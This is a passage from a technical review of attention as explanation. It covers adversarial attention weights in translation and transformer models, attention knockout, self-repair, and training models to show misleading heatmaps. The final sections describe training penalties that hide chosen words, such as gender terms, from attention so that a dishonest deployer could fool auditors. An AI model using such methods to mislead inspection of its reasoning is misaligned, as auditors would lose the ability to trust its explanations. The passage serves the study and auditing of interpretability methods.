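The columns of that table correspond to different experiments, and each experiment needs its own version of the condition.

An experimenter can change the attention weights at one step, record the predicted word, and then restore the original state and word before moving on. The condition then applies to each token separately, requiring either that the top word stay the same or that the probabilities stay close, $\mathrm{TVD}(p'_t, p_t) \le \epsilon$. This tests whether different weights would have produced the same word at that point, given the original history. The result is the percentage of words that meet the condition.

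Alternatively, the experimenter can change every step while feeding the decoder a fixed series of previous words. Engineers call this teacher forcing when the words come from a reference translation. Disturbances now build up in the state, but a wrong word cannot add to them. Here the condition should apply to the worst step:

$$\max_t \ \mathrm{TVD}(p'_t, p_t) \le \epsilon$$

Averaging the TVD over decoding steps would be too lenient. In a 20-word sentence, the model could switch from certainty about one word to certainty about another at one step, a TVD of 1, and the average would be only 0.05 if the other steps didn't change. Jain and Wallace allowed a TVD of up to 0.05 for question answering.

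The conclusion depends on which words the experimenter fixes. If they are the model's own original output and the top word stays the same at every step, a decoder that always picks the likeliest word would have written the same sentence without the words being fixed. If they come from a human translator, the decoder is following a history it might never have produced, so the result does not show what it would have written by itself.

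Finally, the experimenter can let every change run on, with the decoder reading its own words. The condition then applies to the whole sentence, and the adversary's problem becomes

$$\max_{\alpha'_1, \dots, \alpha'_n} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha'_t, \alpha_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y' = y$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the complete translations before and after. A softer version limits the TVD between the two distributions over all possible sentences. Small tolerances then add up. If each step's probabilities move by at most $\epsilon$ whatever words came before, the distribution over $n$-word sentences can move by as much as $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit in Jain and Wallace's text classification, that is 0.18 for 20 words and 0.39 for 50. To guarantee 0.01 for a whole 20-word sentence, the limit per step would have to be about 0.0005.

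Many translation systems also use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and picks the best complete one at the end. With beam search, tampering may change the final translation even if it never changes the top word at any step.

The links between steps also affect the other half of the definition, the JSD between the adversary's weights and the model's own. After the first change, two sets of weights could count as the model's own at step $t+1$. In the worked example, they are the (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) of the untouched run and the (0.16, 0.48, 0.36) that the model computes from its disturbed state. The untouched run is the better baseline for an auditor, because the adversary wants to replace that run's heatmap. The disturbed run is more relevant to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that a model might never produce the adversary's weights. Neither comparison works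 once the two translations differ in length or word order, because row $t$ of one heatmap no longer matches row $t$ of the other.

### One word at a time

Moradi and colleagues changed each decoding step in isolation. They trained a German-to-English LSTM with two layers, 500-dimensional states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words on sentences of up to 50 tokens. A later thesis, Moradi (2020), *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, reports that a model of the same design has about 82 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The 2019 model translated the test set into 139,465 tokens, of which 68% were function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation or end-of-sentence tokens, and 32% were content words.

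For each token, they replaced the attention weights in seven ways and checked whether the model still produced the same token. Only three of these were attempts to find contradictory weights, which no longer favour the source word the model had attended to most; the other four were diagnostic.

| Weights used instead of the model's own | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled so that the top weight moves | 33% | 6% |
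| Equal on all source words | 53% | 11% |
| Top weight removed, others rescaled | 52% | 15% |
| **At least one of these three** | **68%** | **21%** |
| All zero | 9% | 0% |
| All on the encoder's last state | 20% | 2% |
| All on the top source word | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, others made equal | 86% | 86% |

Across both kinds of word, contradictory weights existed for about 53% of the tokens. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) reports almost the same results for a second model, which translates Czech to English. Its figures, again counted token by token, were 67% and 22%.

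Moradi and colleagues explain the gap between function and content words by saying that function words depend more on the English already written, and content words more on the German source. The diagnostic rows support this, since putting all the weight on the top source word kept 83% of content words but only 71% of function words. Function words seem to need information from more of the sentence.

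The content words that survived most often include "bit" (88% of its occurrences), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%). These often complete set phrases such as "a little bit", "of course" and "united states", so the model probably predicted them mostly from the previous word, which the isolated test always supplies correctly. "United" survived in only 62% of cases, so if the tampering had continued across both words, the model would often have had to predict "states" without "united" before it.

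The model still produced the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases when given contradictory attention weights. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to hidden units, identified in earlier research, that track the translation's length. They advise against using attention to find out why a model stops too early, a common reason for missing text in translations. The advice is sound, but their conclusion that the token does not depend on information from attention is stronger than the evidence supports. All three kinds of contradictory weights still gave the decoder a mixture of source states, which may have been necessary to produce the token.

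Setting all the attention weights to zero might have settled the question, but the result is hard to interpret. Commas were the only tokens preserved, and Moradi and colleagues took this to mean that the decoder predicts commas well without attention. But the translations contain 8,582 commas, almost exactly 9% of the function words, so a decoder that wrote a comma at every step would get the same score. Such a breakdown would not be surprising, because the model never received an all-zero context vector in training.

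### What 68% and 21% are bounds on

Moradi and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds because they tried only three kinds of contradictory weights for each token, and a search over all possible weights could only raise the percentages. But their standard for a contradiction was easier to meet than Jain and Wallace's. If the original weights are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, removing the top one gives 0, 0.65 and 0.35, which counts as contradictory even though the top two weights were almost equal to begin with. On the output side, a word whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as preserved if no other word becomes more probable, while the TVD is at least 0.6. The percentages are therefore lower bounds for "a different top source word and the same top output word", not for the stricter definition with a maximised JSD and a small $\epsilon$.

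The isolated figures are not lower bounds when a change to the attention weights also affects later steps. If a method such as making the weights equal is applied at a single step, the whole sentence can stay the same only if the word at that step does. With a decoder that always picks the most likely word, the isolated figure for that method (53% of function words and 11% of content words unchanged) is therefore an upper bound on how often the sentence stays the same. How far the true figure falls below that bound depends on the effect on later steps, which the experiment deliberately removed.

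Replacing the heatmap for a whole translation is harder still, because all the rows have to change together. If each token had an independent 53% chance of surviving, a 20-token sentence would keep all its tokens about three times in a million. Survival is not independent across tokens, and a better search would raise the 53%, but even a high survival rate per token can leave almost no whole sentences intact.

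### Why a substitute usually leaves a trace

The isolated procedure would be harmless if the adversary could find different weights that give exactly the same context vector, because no change would then carry over to later steps. With 500-dimensional states, the counting rule for single predictions guarantees such weights only for sentences of at least 502 tokens. In a 50-token sentence, the original weights are generally the only solution.

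Almost every contradictory set of weights in the 2019 experiment must therefore have changed the context vector, and so the state the decoder would have used next. Restoring the original state hid this effect. The adversary also could not have kept the current word's probabilities exactly the same, because the 50,000 logits depend on the context vector and generally determine it. An adversary can preserve only the ranking of the words, or the probabilities to within some tolerance.

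Links between decoding steps do not rule out adversarial attention for whole sentences. Because LSTM states tend to resemble each other, changing the attention may shift the context only slightly, and the effect of a slight shift on a recurrent decoder may fade within a few steps. But the adversary has to rely on this fading and on wide margins between the scores of candidate words.

### Changing every step at once

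In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) altered the attention weights throughout a translation and scored the result by BLEU. They trained recurrent English-to-German models on Multi30k, a set of image descriptions, and on news commentary. In one condition they made the weights uniform only during translation, and in the other they made them uniform during training as well.

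| Attention weights | Multi30k (BLEU) | News Commentary (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 31.3 | 12.6 |
| Uniform in training and translation | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| Uniform in translation only | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Shuffling the learned weights did slightly more damage than making them uniform. In text classification, by contrast, imposing uniform weights on a trained model lowered accuracy by 6.3 points from 90.7 on IMDb and by 0.7 points from 96.4 on AG News. Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism that some classifiers hardly need attention does not apply to these translation models.

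Moradi and colleagues' figures suggest that BLEU could have collapsed to 1.9 without errors accumulating from one word to the next. Uniform weights preserved about 40% of their tokens when each decoding step was tested in isolation. BLEU combines the matches for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. If 40% of the words survived at random positions, about 16% of pairs, 6% of triples and 3% of runs of four would remain intact. The geometric mean of these four rates is about 10%, so BLEU would fall by about 90%, compared with the 94% drop that Vashishth and colleagues observed on both datasets. The comparison is rough, since the models and languages differ, but it means that the BLEU scores cannot be used to measure how much errors carry over between steps. Measuring that would require imposing the same weights on the same model with and without restoring the state, which neither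 group reports doing.

Vashishth and colleagues argue more broadly that in a classifier, a word's score depends only on that word's hidden state and fixed parameters, so attention acts like a gate that lets more or less of each word through. In translation, the score also depends on the decoder's state, and they argue that the weights then do reflect the model's reasoning. This helps explain why changing the weights does more harm in translation. But the experiment shows only that *some* changes ruin the output. Jain and Wallace's case depends on there being *at least one* very different set of weights that leaves the output unchanged, and trying uniform or shuffled weights is a poor way to look for one.

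The model trained with uniform weights recovered 19 of the 29 BLEU points lost on Multi30k. Evidently, the rest of the network can learn to compensate for much of what attention supplied. An adversary who retrains the model, as Pruthi and colleagues did for translation and other tasks, therefore has far more freedom to manipulate attention than one who overwrites the weights after training.

Dou and colleagues found another obstacle to letting a change affect later decoding steps, though they were trying to improve training, not attack a model. They imposed one model's attention weights on a second model that was reading its own generated words. This worked well for speech synthesis, where the sounds have to follow the order of the text, but it could make English-to-Vietnamese translation worse. They suspected that the second model was putting its words in a different but equally valid order,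 so the imposed weights pointed to the wrong source words. When they fed it the reference words that matched the weights, the average score rose by 0.35 BLEU over the usual 26.35, and nine of ten models improved. An adversary who prepares the weights for every step in advance faces the same mismatch as soon as one word changes, and would have to recompute the weights for the remaining steps.

None of these groups searched for weights that mislead a reader across a whole translation while each change carries forward into later decoding steps. Strobelt and colleagues' tool lets a user try a small version of this experiment by hand. In a model that converts dates to a standard format, the attention for the last digits of the year was split between the inputs 8 and 9. A user can click on one of them to redirect the attention at that position and see the effect on the model's output. The tool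 changes one position at a time, and the paper reports no measurements of how often the rest of the output stays the same.

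## How do layers and heads change the definition in self-attention models?

Each transformer layer takes the previous layer's output as input. If an experimenter changes the attention weights in one layer, the next layer builds its queries, keys and values from altered vectors, so it computes different weights too. Defining an adversarial attention distribution for a transformer therefore raises the same problem as for a recurrent decoder, except that the change passes from layer to layer instead of through a hidden state carried between decoding steps. The heads add another problem, because a single layer has several sets of weights for the same position.

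### How a change spreads

Leaving out normalisation, a layer updates the vector at position $i$ as follows:

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, v_j^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on position $j$, $v_j^{\ell,h}$ is that position's value vector, $W_O^{\ell,h}$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward network.

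Changing the attention weights at position $i$ changes $x_i^{\ell+1}$. The next layer computes the position's query, key and value from that vector. The query affects where the position attends, the key affects how much other positions attend to it, and the value affects what they get from it.

In a model that generates text, both kinds of dependency act together. The model stores the keys and values of every position and reads them again for each new word, so a change at one position spreads up through the layers and forward through the text. If the change also produces a different word, that word further disturbs the text that follows, as it would in a recurrent decoder.

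The last layer is an exception. No later layer turns its output into keys and values, so changing its attention weights affects only the probabilities of the current word. If the model always picks the most likely word and the change doesn't alter that choice, the rest of the output also stays the same.

Because the stored keys and values persist, an experiment on generated text must also specify when the tampering begins. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks a model's attention to an image while the model answers a question, but keeps the keys and values computed before the block. Text positions that attended to the image earlier may still hold information from it, which the model can use indirectly.

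### What a definition has to specify

BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 sets of attention weights for every position. A definition must specify which of them the adversary may change, how to combine the distances, and what happens in later layers.

| Choice | Option | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer | Whether the output depends on that layer's weights when later layers can respond |
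| | All layers | Whether a completely different set of heatmaps could accompany the same output |
| Heads | One at a time | The effect of each head while other heads can stand in for it |
| | Several together | The joint effect, including that of heads that duplicate each other |
| Distance | Mean over heads | The typical change |
| | Maximum over heads | The largest change in any single head |
| Later attention patterns | Recomputed | The full effect, as in a running model |
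| | Frozen | Only the effect of changed vectors passing through unchanged weights |

Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that do the same job. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed two heads from a 14-million-parameter model at different points in training. After 2,000 steps, removing both did much more damage to the layer's representations than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

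The mean and the maximum can give opposite verdicts. If an adversary completely changes one of BERT's 144 heads and leaves the others alone, the maximum JSD is 0.693 but the mean is only 0.005. The maximum is easy to raise, since the adversary can pick a head that the output hardly depends on. An auditor who wants to know whether *every* heatmap could have been different needs the minimum over heads. (People who train a model to hide its attention also have to choose between the mean and the maximum.)

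Many visualisations average the heads into one heatmap. If two heads exchange their patterns, that heatmap doesn't change, even if the JSD for each head is at its maximum. The JSD between averaged heatmaps is never larger than the average of the heads' separate JSDs.

Whether to freeze or recompute attention patterns in later layers matters just as much. Suppose a layer reads two words with keys 1 and 0 and values 2 and −2. It uses the current position's number as its query and adds the result to that number. In an untouched run, the number is 0, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the layer adds nothing. An adversary changes the layer below so that the number is 1. With frozen weights, this layer still adds nothing, so the output is 1. With recomputed weights of 0.73 and 0.27, it adds 0.92, so the output is 1.92. If the model's answer flips at 1.5, the adversary changes the answer only when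 the weights are recomputed, as they are in practice.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removed attention heads both with and without freezing the remaining attention weights. To freeze them, the study ran the model once to record all the attention weights, then ran it again without the chosen heads, using the recorded weights for the rest. The two methods gave similar results in this study, but they can differ, as the example shows.

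Recent experiments also use patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patches each of a vision-language model's 1,152 heads separately and lets all later computation run normally. In one version, it keeps a head's query, replaces the image keys with those from another prompt, and recomputes the head's scores for the image. The head's own scoring rule produces the new weights, which partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that a model might never produce the weights an experimenter imposes.

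### Different weights with exactly the same output

An adversary can avoid all these knock-on effects by finding different weights that leave a head's output exactly the same. Everything later in the network then stays the same too, whether or not the experimenter freezes the later attention patterns. Brunner and colleagues proved in 2019 that such weights exist whenever the input is long enough relative to the dimension of the head's value vectors.

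Counting the free directions for an attention head works as it does for a classifier's context vector, with value vectors in place of hidden states. For one position, the head's output is $aT$, where $a$ is the row of weights and row $j$ of the matrix $T$ is token $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. Because value vectors have $d_v$ components, $T$ has rank at most $d_v$. The $n$ weights must also sum to one, so they have at least $n - d_v - 1$ free directions in which they can change without changing the output.

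With a 64-dimensional head and 128 tokens, each position has 128 weights and at most 65 equations, which leaves at least 63 free directions. A single head therefore has at least 8,064 free directions over all 128 positions. In a model that generates text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first 65 positions have no guaranteed free directions and the 128th has at least 63.

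Recurrent translation models usually average whole hidden states, which are much wider than the value vectors in one transformer head. Moradi and colleagues' system has 500-dimensional states, so the attention weights over a 128-token sentence normally could not change without changing the output. A transformer divides its width among its heads, so keeping one head's output fixed puts far fewer conditions on that head's weights.

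Brunner and colleagues also proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that $T$ maps to zero. On Wikipedia passages, BERT's effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens, but their correlation fell as the passages grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This peak disappears in effective attention. However, effective attention can include negative weights, so it does not divide a head's attention into shares.

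### Objections and replies

A head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and Brunner and colleagues' proof leaves out this step. With 64-dimensional keys, the score matrix has rank at most 64, but an arbitrary set of weights for 128 tokens may require rank 127. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. It built 1,000 random alternative sets of weights for each review, and all of them required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

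Random sampling is a poor way to look for the exceptions, though. Score matrices of rank 64 can produce a 12,224-dimensional family of weights for 128 tokens, and keeping every position's output fixed imposes 8,192 equations. The difference is 4,032, which suggests that the rank limit only halves the adversary's freedom.

To use that freedom, the adversary must be able to choose new queries and keys, for example by retraining the head, because a head with fixed parameters computes only one set of weights for a given input. If the adversary can change only one position's query, the query's 64 components must satisfy 64 equations, which generally leaves no freedom to change the weights.

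The same paper offers a design in which the weights are more often unique. It widens the value vectors to 512 dimensions and adds the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. On film reviews, the null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy with 64-dimensional keys was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design. But these were single-layer encoders trained from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about the drawbacks of the same change in a large language model.

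In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to defend attention as an explanation by defining "efficient attention". It uses a projection to remove only those changes to the weights that preserve both the head's output and the sum of the weights. All sets of weights that give the same output then have the same efficient attention, which removes the ambiguity between them.

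They also claim to prove that efficient attention is always a probability distribution, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose three tokens contribute 0, 1 and 2, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The only changes to the weights that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Removing the component in that direction leaves weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, and a probability cannot be negative. Efficient attention identifies which part of the weights affects the head's output, but like effective attention, it cannot always serve as a heatmap.

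### Why a large weight can have little influence

Even a unique set of weights doesn't measure how much each token contributes, because tokens have value vectors of different lengths. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore measures the length of each weighted vector after multiplying it by the head's output matrix.

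In BERT, separator tokens got large attention weights but contributed little. Their weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although both got about the same attention weights.

The weight on a separator still matters, because attending to the separator lets a head add almost nothing. The weights sum to one, so any weight taken off the separator must go to other tokens, usually ones with longer vectors. However, an adversary can move weight from one separator to another with little effect on the head's output, and the JSD would still be large.

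Residual connections are another reason for caution, because they carry a position's representation forward even when a head at that position puts no weight on it.

The vectors also stop representing single words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median share was 31% after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A weight on position $j$ in a late layer is therefore a weight on a mixture of words. Even so, a trained linear map followed by a search for the nearest input word identified the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors.

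### Cross-attention in translation and speech

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that a translation model used its attention weights to control how much it took from the source. They trained a six-layer German-to-English transformer and measured how much each next word depended on the German source and on the English prefix (the part already written). They added slight noise to the words of one while keeping the other unchanged, for each in turn, and recorded how much the next word's probability varied.

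In one sentence, the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English prefix, which already contained "ladies and". Much of the cross-attention at that point went to the final full stop and the end-of-sentence token of the German source. The value vector of the end-of-sentence token was close to zero in every head, so attending to it added almost nothing from the source, and the residual connection passed the prefix on. In one of five training runs, the model used the full stop for this purpose instead.

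More than half the attention went to these final tokens for 49% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 7% of numerals. This fits Moradi and colleagues' explanation for why so much tampering with attention left function words unchanged in their recurrent model.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that these weights correctly indicate how little the source contributed, even though they would be errors if the heatmap were read as a word alignment. They conclude that cross-attention is a good explanation for translation models. That seems right only if the reader also knows which tokens have near-zero values. When they ignored the weights on the final tokens, the alignment error fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the smaller weights still contained information about the relevant German words.

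Speech models give a less favourable picture. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention with saliency maps, which they made by masking parts of the audio and measuring how the output changed. In an English speech recogniser with 125 million parameters, the choice of heads and layers made a large difference:

| Cross-attention used | Correlation with the saliency map |
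|---|---|
| First decoder layer, heads averaged | 0.11 |
| Best single head in any layer | 0.52 |
| Sixth (last) decoder layer, heads averaged | 0.59 |
| All heads and layers averaged | 0.58 |

When Papi and colleagues compared the full average with the importance of the encoder's outputs instead of the audio, the correlation rose to 0.75, so some of the mismatch comes from the encoder mixing information across time. They interpret such correlations as the share of relevance that attention captures, hence the "half" in their title. That interpretation is generous, since a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variance.

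### Blocking links

In large language models, researchers often block attention links instead of searching for alternative weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this method attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, they set the score between them to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers. The softmax then gives that link zero weight and divides its share among the others.

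They gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They then blocked attention from the last position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

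Blocking the first position did substantial damage whichever word was there, which is a side effect of the method. When that position was left unblocked, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, so the 60% figure partly reflects something other than information about the subject.

When Geva and colleagues blocked the non-subject words in just one layer of GPT-2, the probability hardly changed. There are several possible reasons for a result like this:

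- **The model has already read the information.** *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied trigger words that make a model change language. Blocking access to them only in late layers had no effect, because by layer 17 the model had already read the trigger information and written it into the last position's vector. The signal faded gradually as the block extended back to that layer.
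- **The information takes an indirect route.** In an audio model, an answer can draw on the sound directly, or the words of the prompt can pick up the information first and pass it on. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) blocks these routes separately.
- **Other layers can read it too.** *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) therefore blocks a link in a growing set of layers, once starting from the bottom of the network and once from the top.

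Blocking more layers closes these routes but does more general damage, which makes a drop in performance harder to interpret. To account for this, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also blocks other kinds of links in the same layers for comparison. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from an identity to the item associated with it, then compares this with blocking attention from an unrelated identity to the same item.

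Blocking an attention link (a knockout) without changing the output also produces an adversarial attention distribution. If the blocked link held 90% of a head's weight, the JSD between the old and new weights is about 0.53. But if the link is blocked in only one layer, the output may be stable only because the information arrived by another route.

The opposite experiment has a similar weakness. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a small transformer a corrupted input, then restored the correct keys and values in its second layer, which fully recovered its performance on a copying task. But the first layer normally does that task, so the second layer's attention was sufficient but not necessary.

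### When later layers compensate

Removing a head or another component often does less damage than expected because later parts of the network seem to compensate, which researchers call self-repair. This complicates any definition that relies on an unchanged output, since a head can matter a great deal and still appear unnecessary.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later parts oppose the component all the time, rather than reacting to damage. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the answer, they varied the signal in steps from its normal value to its opposite. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

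Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later component subtracts 4 in response. Removing the head lowers the score by 6 if the later component can respond, but by 10 if the experimenter holds that component fixed. Freezing later attention patterns gives a drop between the two, because it blocks only the compensation that works by changing where later heads attend. Ahmad and colleagues studied mostly neurons and measured a single output word, so the size of this effect for attention patterns in generated text is still unknown.

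Layers can oppose each other even without tampering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to each position's vector. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The strength of the reversal depended on how much the previous layer had contributed, so the next layer may partly cancel a change to one layer's attention. GPT-2, which many knockout and patching experiments have used, did not show this pattern, so results from tampering with one of its layers may not carry over to newer models.

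## Can a model be trained to show misleading attention?

When an adversary overwrites a model's attention weights, later decoding steps or layers also change, and the adversary has to contain those changes. Training the model to compute the misleading weights itself avoids this problem, because the later states and layers are trained to work with those weights and there is no original run to deviate from. It also answers the objection that a model might never produce such weights, since the trained model produces them.

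Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and searched for different attention weights for each text. Retraining changes the hidden states as well as the attention weights, so it can't show that the original model's heatmap was wrong. But an auditor needs to know whether to trust an unfamiliar model's heatmap, and retraining can show that such a heatmap may be worthless.

"Output unchanged" also needs a new meaning when there are two models to compare. Two groups that tried this kind of training in 2019 defined it differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the second model to match the first one's prediction on every text, while Pruthi and colleagues required only that accuracy stay about the same.

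### An adversary that copies predictions

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an ordinary LSTM classifier $b$, then trained an adversary $a$ to minimise the following loss, summed over the texts in each batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The TVD term rewards the adversary for copying the first model's predictions, and the KL term rewards it for attending differently. The number $\lambda$ sets how much prediction error the adversary will accept for a given gain in distance. The true labels appear nowhere in the loss, so Wiegreffe and Pinter checked accuracy separately. These are the most accurate adversaries whose attention differed from the ordinary model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4:

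| Dataset | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | TVD of predictions | JSD of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Training a model to show misleading attention barely lowers its F1. Even the TVD overstates the effect on predictions, because a model trained with $\lambda = 0$, which only copies the original model's predictions, already had a TVD of 0.032 on SST and 0.011 on IMDb. The attention of these $\lambda = 0$ models was also close to the original, with a JSD of 0.04 to 0.10 across the four datasets, so the misleading patterns appeared only when the loss rewarded them.

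Larger distances lowered F1 much more on some datasets than on others. On IMDb, F1 was still 0.888 when the JSD reached 0.691, almost the maximum. On diabetes, it fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, below the 0.706 of a model with uniform attention. Overall, the trained adversaries lost more prediction accuracy for the same distance than Jain and Wallace's search did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression left by that search "a considerable exaggeration". But they accept that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

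The KL term has the side effect of pushing the adversary toward heatmaps that are visibly wrong. For any heatmap from the ordinary model, the divergence is largest when the adversary puts all its weight on the word that the ordinary model weighted least. If the ordinary weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the maximum is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, at (0, 0, 1). When Pruthi and colleagues trained a model with this loss, it put all its attention on a single uninformative word in most texts.

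### The guide test

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversarial models' attention weights to the same word-level network they had used to test ordinary attention. That network can do well only if the weights favor useful words. They reported its F1 scores.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
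| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights gave worse results than no guidance. A network that labelled every SST sentence positive would have scored about 0.67.

These adversaries, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001, were more extreme than those in the previous table. The IMDb adversary still scored 0.905 with its weights applied to the LSTM's hidden states, but the same weights gave only 0.700 over isolated words. The difference must come from information about other words in the hidden states. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690.

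Anemia is the exception, and Wiegreffe and Pinter offer two reasons. Most of the records are positive, and a few telltale words probably determine the positive cases, which makes the useful attention patterns hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed slightly closer to the original on Anemia (a JSD of 0.58, against more than 0.61 elsewhere), but this small difference seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

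Wiegreffe and Pinter take the test as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about words, which an adversary cannot easily imitate. That is a fair conclusion about ordinary training, but it is less useful to an auditor. With enough labelled texts, an auditor could run the guide test on a suspect model and would probably catch an adversary of this kind. But the test would work poorly on a model that hides only a few words and attends sensibly to the rest.

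Wen and colleagues used the same loss in 2022 and found that on question answering and on inference between sentences, it failed to produce attention that differed from the original. They don't explain why. These tasks may require the model to find a particular fact, which would leave fewer parts of the text it can attend to.

The method also worked on classification, with JSDs from 0.19 on tweets to 0.66 on AG News. Yet the adversaries' attention weights still tracked how much information each hidden state held about the output, and the rank correlation between the two fell by at most 0.09. This is compatible with the guide test if training moved the information to different hidden states and the attention weights shifted with it. The weights would then correctly indicate which hidden states were informative, but still be misleading about which words mattered.

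### Hiding chosen words

A dishonest company would have little use for a heatmap that is merely different. It would want one that leaves out the embarrassing words. Pruthi and colleagues therefore picked a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for an impermissible word and 0 for any other, so the sum is the total attention on impermissible words. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2.3 if those words get 90% of the attention, 0.69 if they get half, and 0.01 if they get 1%.

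A short calculation suggests why the penalty can win at so little cost. In a yes-or-no classifier, let $g_i$ be the contribution of word $i$ per unit of attention, $z$ the weighted average of these contributions, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, "yes". If the hidden states stay fixed, the derivative of the total loss with respect to the attention score $e_i$ of an impermissible word is

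$$\frac{\partial (\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{R})}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i \big[\lambda - (1-p)(g_i - z)\big]$$

Training lowers the score whenever the bracket is positive. Once the model is confident, $1-p$ is tiny and the task loss has almost no effect on the attention weights, while the penalty remains as strong as before. At $p = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a word would need a contribution more than 10 above the average to keep its attention. If the lost attention starts to hurt the prediction, $1-p$ grows again, but the model can then improve the prediction by changing its hidden states instead of its attention weights.

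BERT has many attention heads, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. One averages it over the heads, and the other applies it only to the head with the most attention on impermissible words, in case an auditor checks each head separately. If one of twelve heads gives those words 90% of its attention and the others give them none, the mean penalty is 0.19 and the maximum penalty is 2.3. In practice, the heads of an ordinary BERT trained to guess occupations gave gender words 13.9% of their attention on average, but the head that attended to them most gave them 99.7%.

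### What it cost in accuracy

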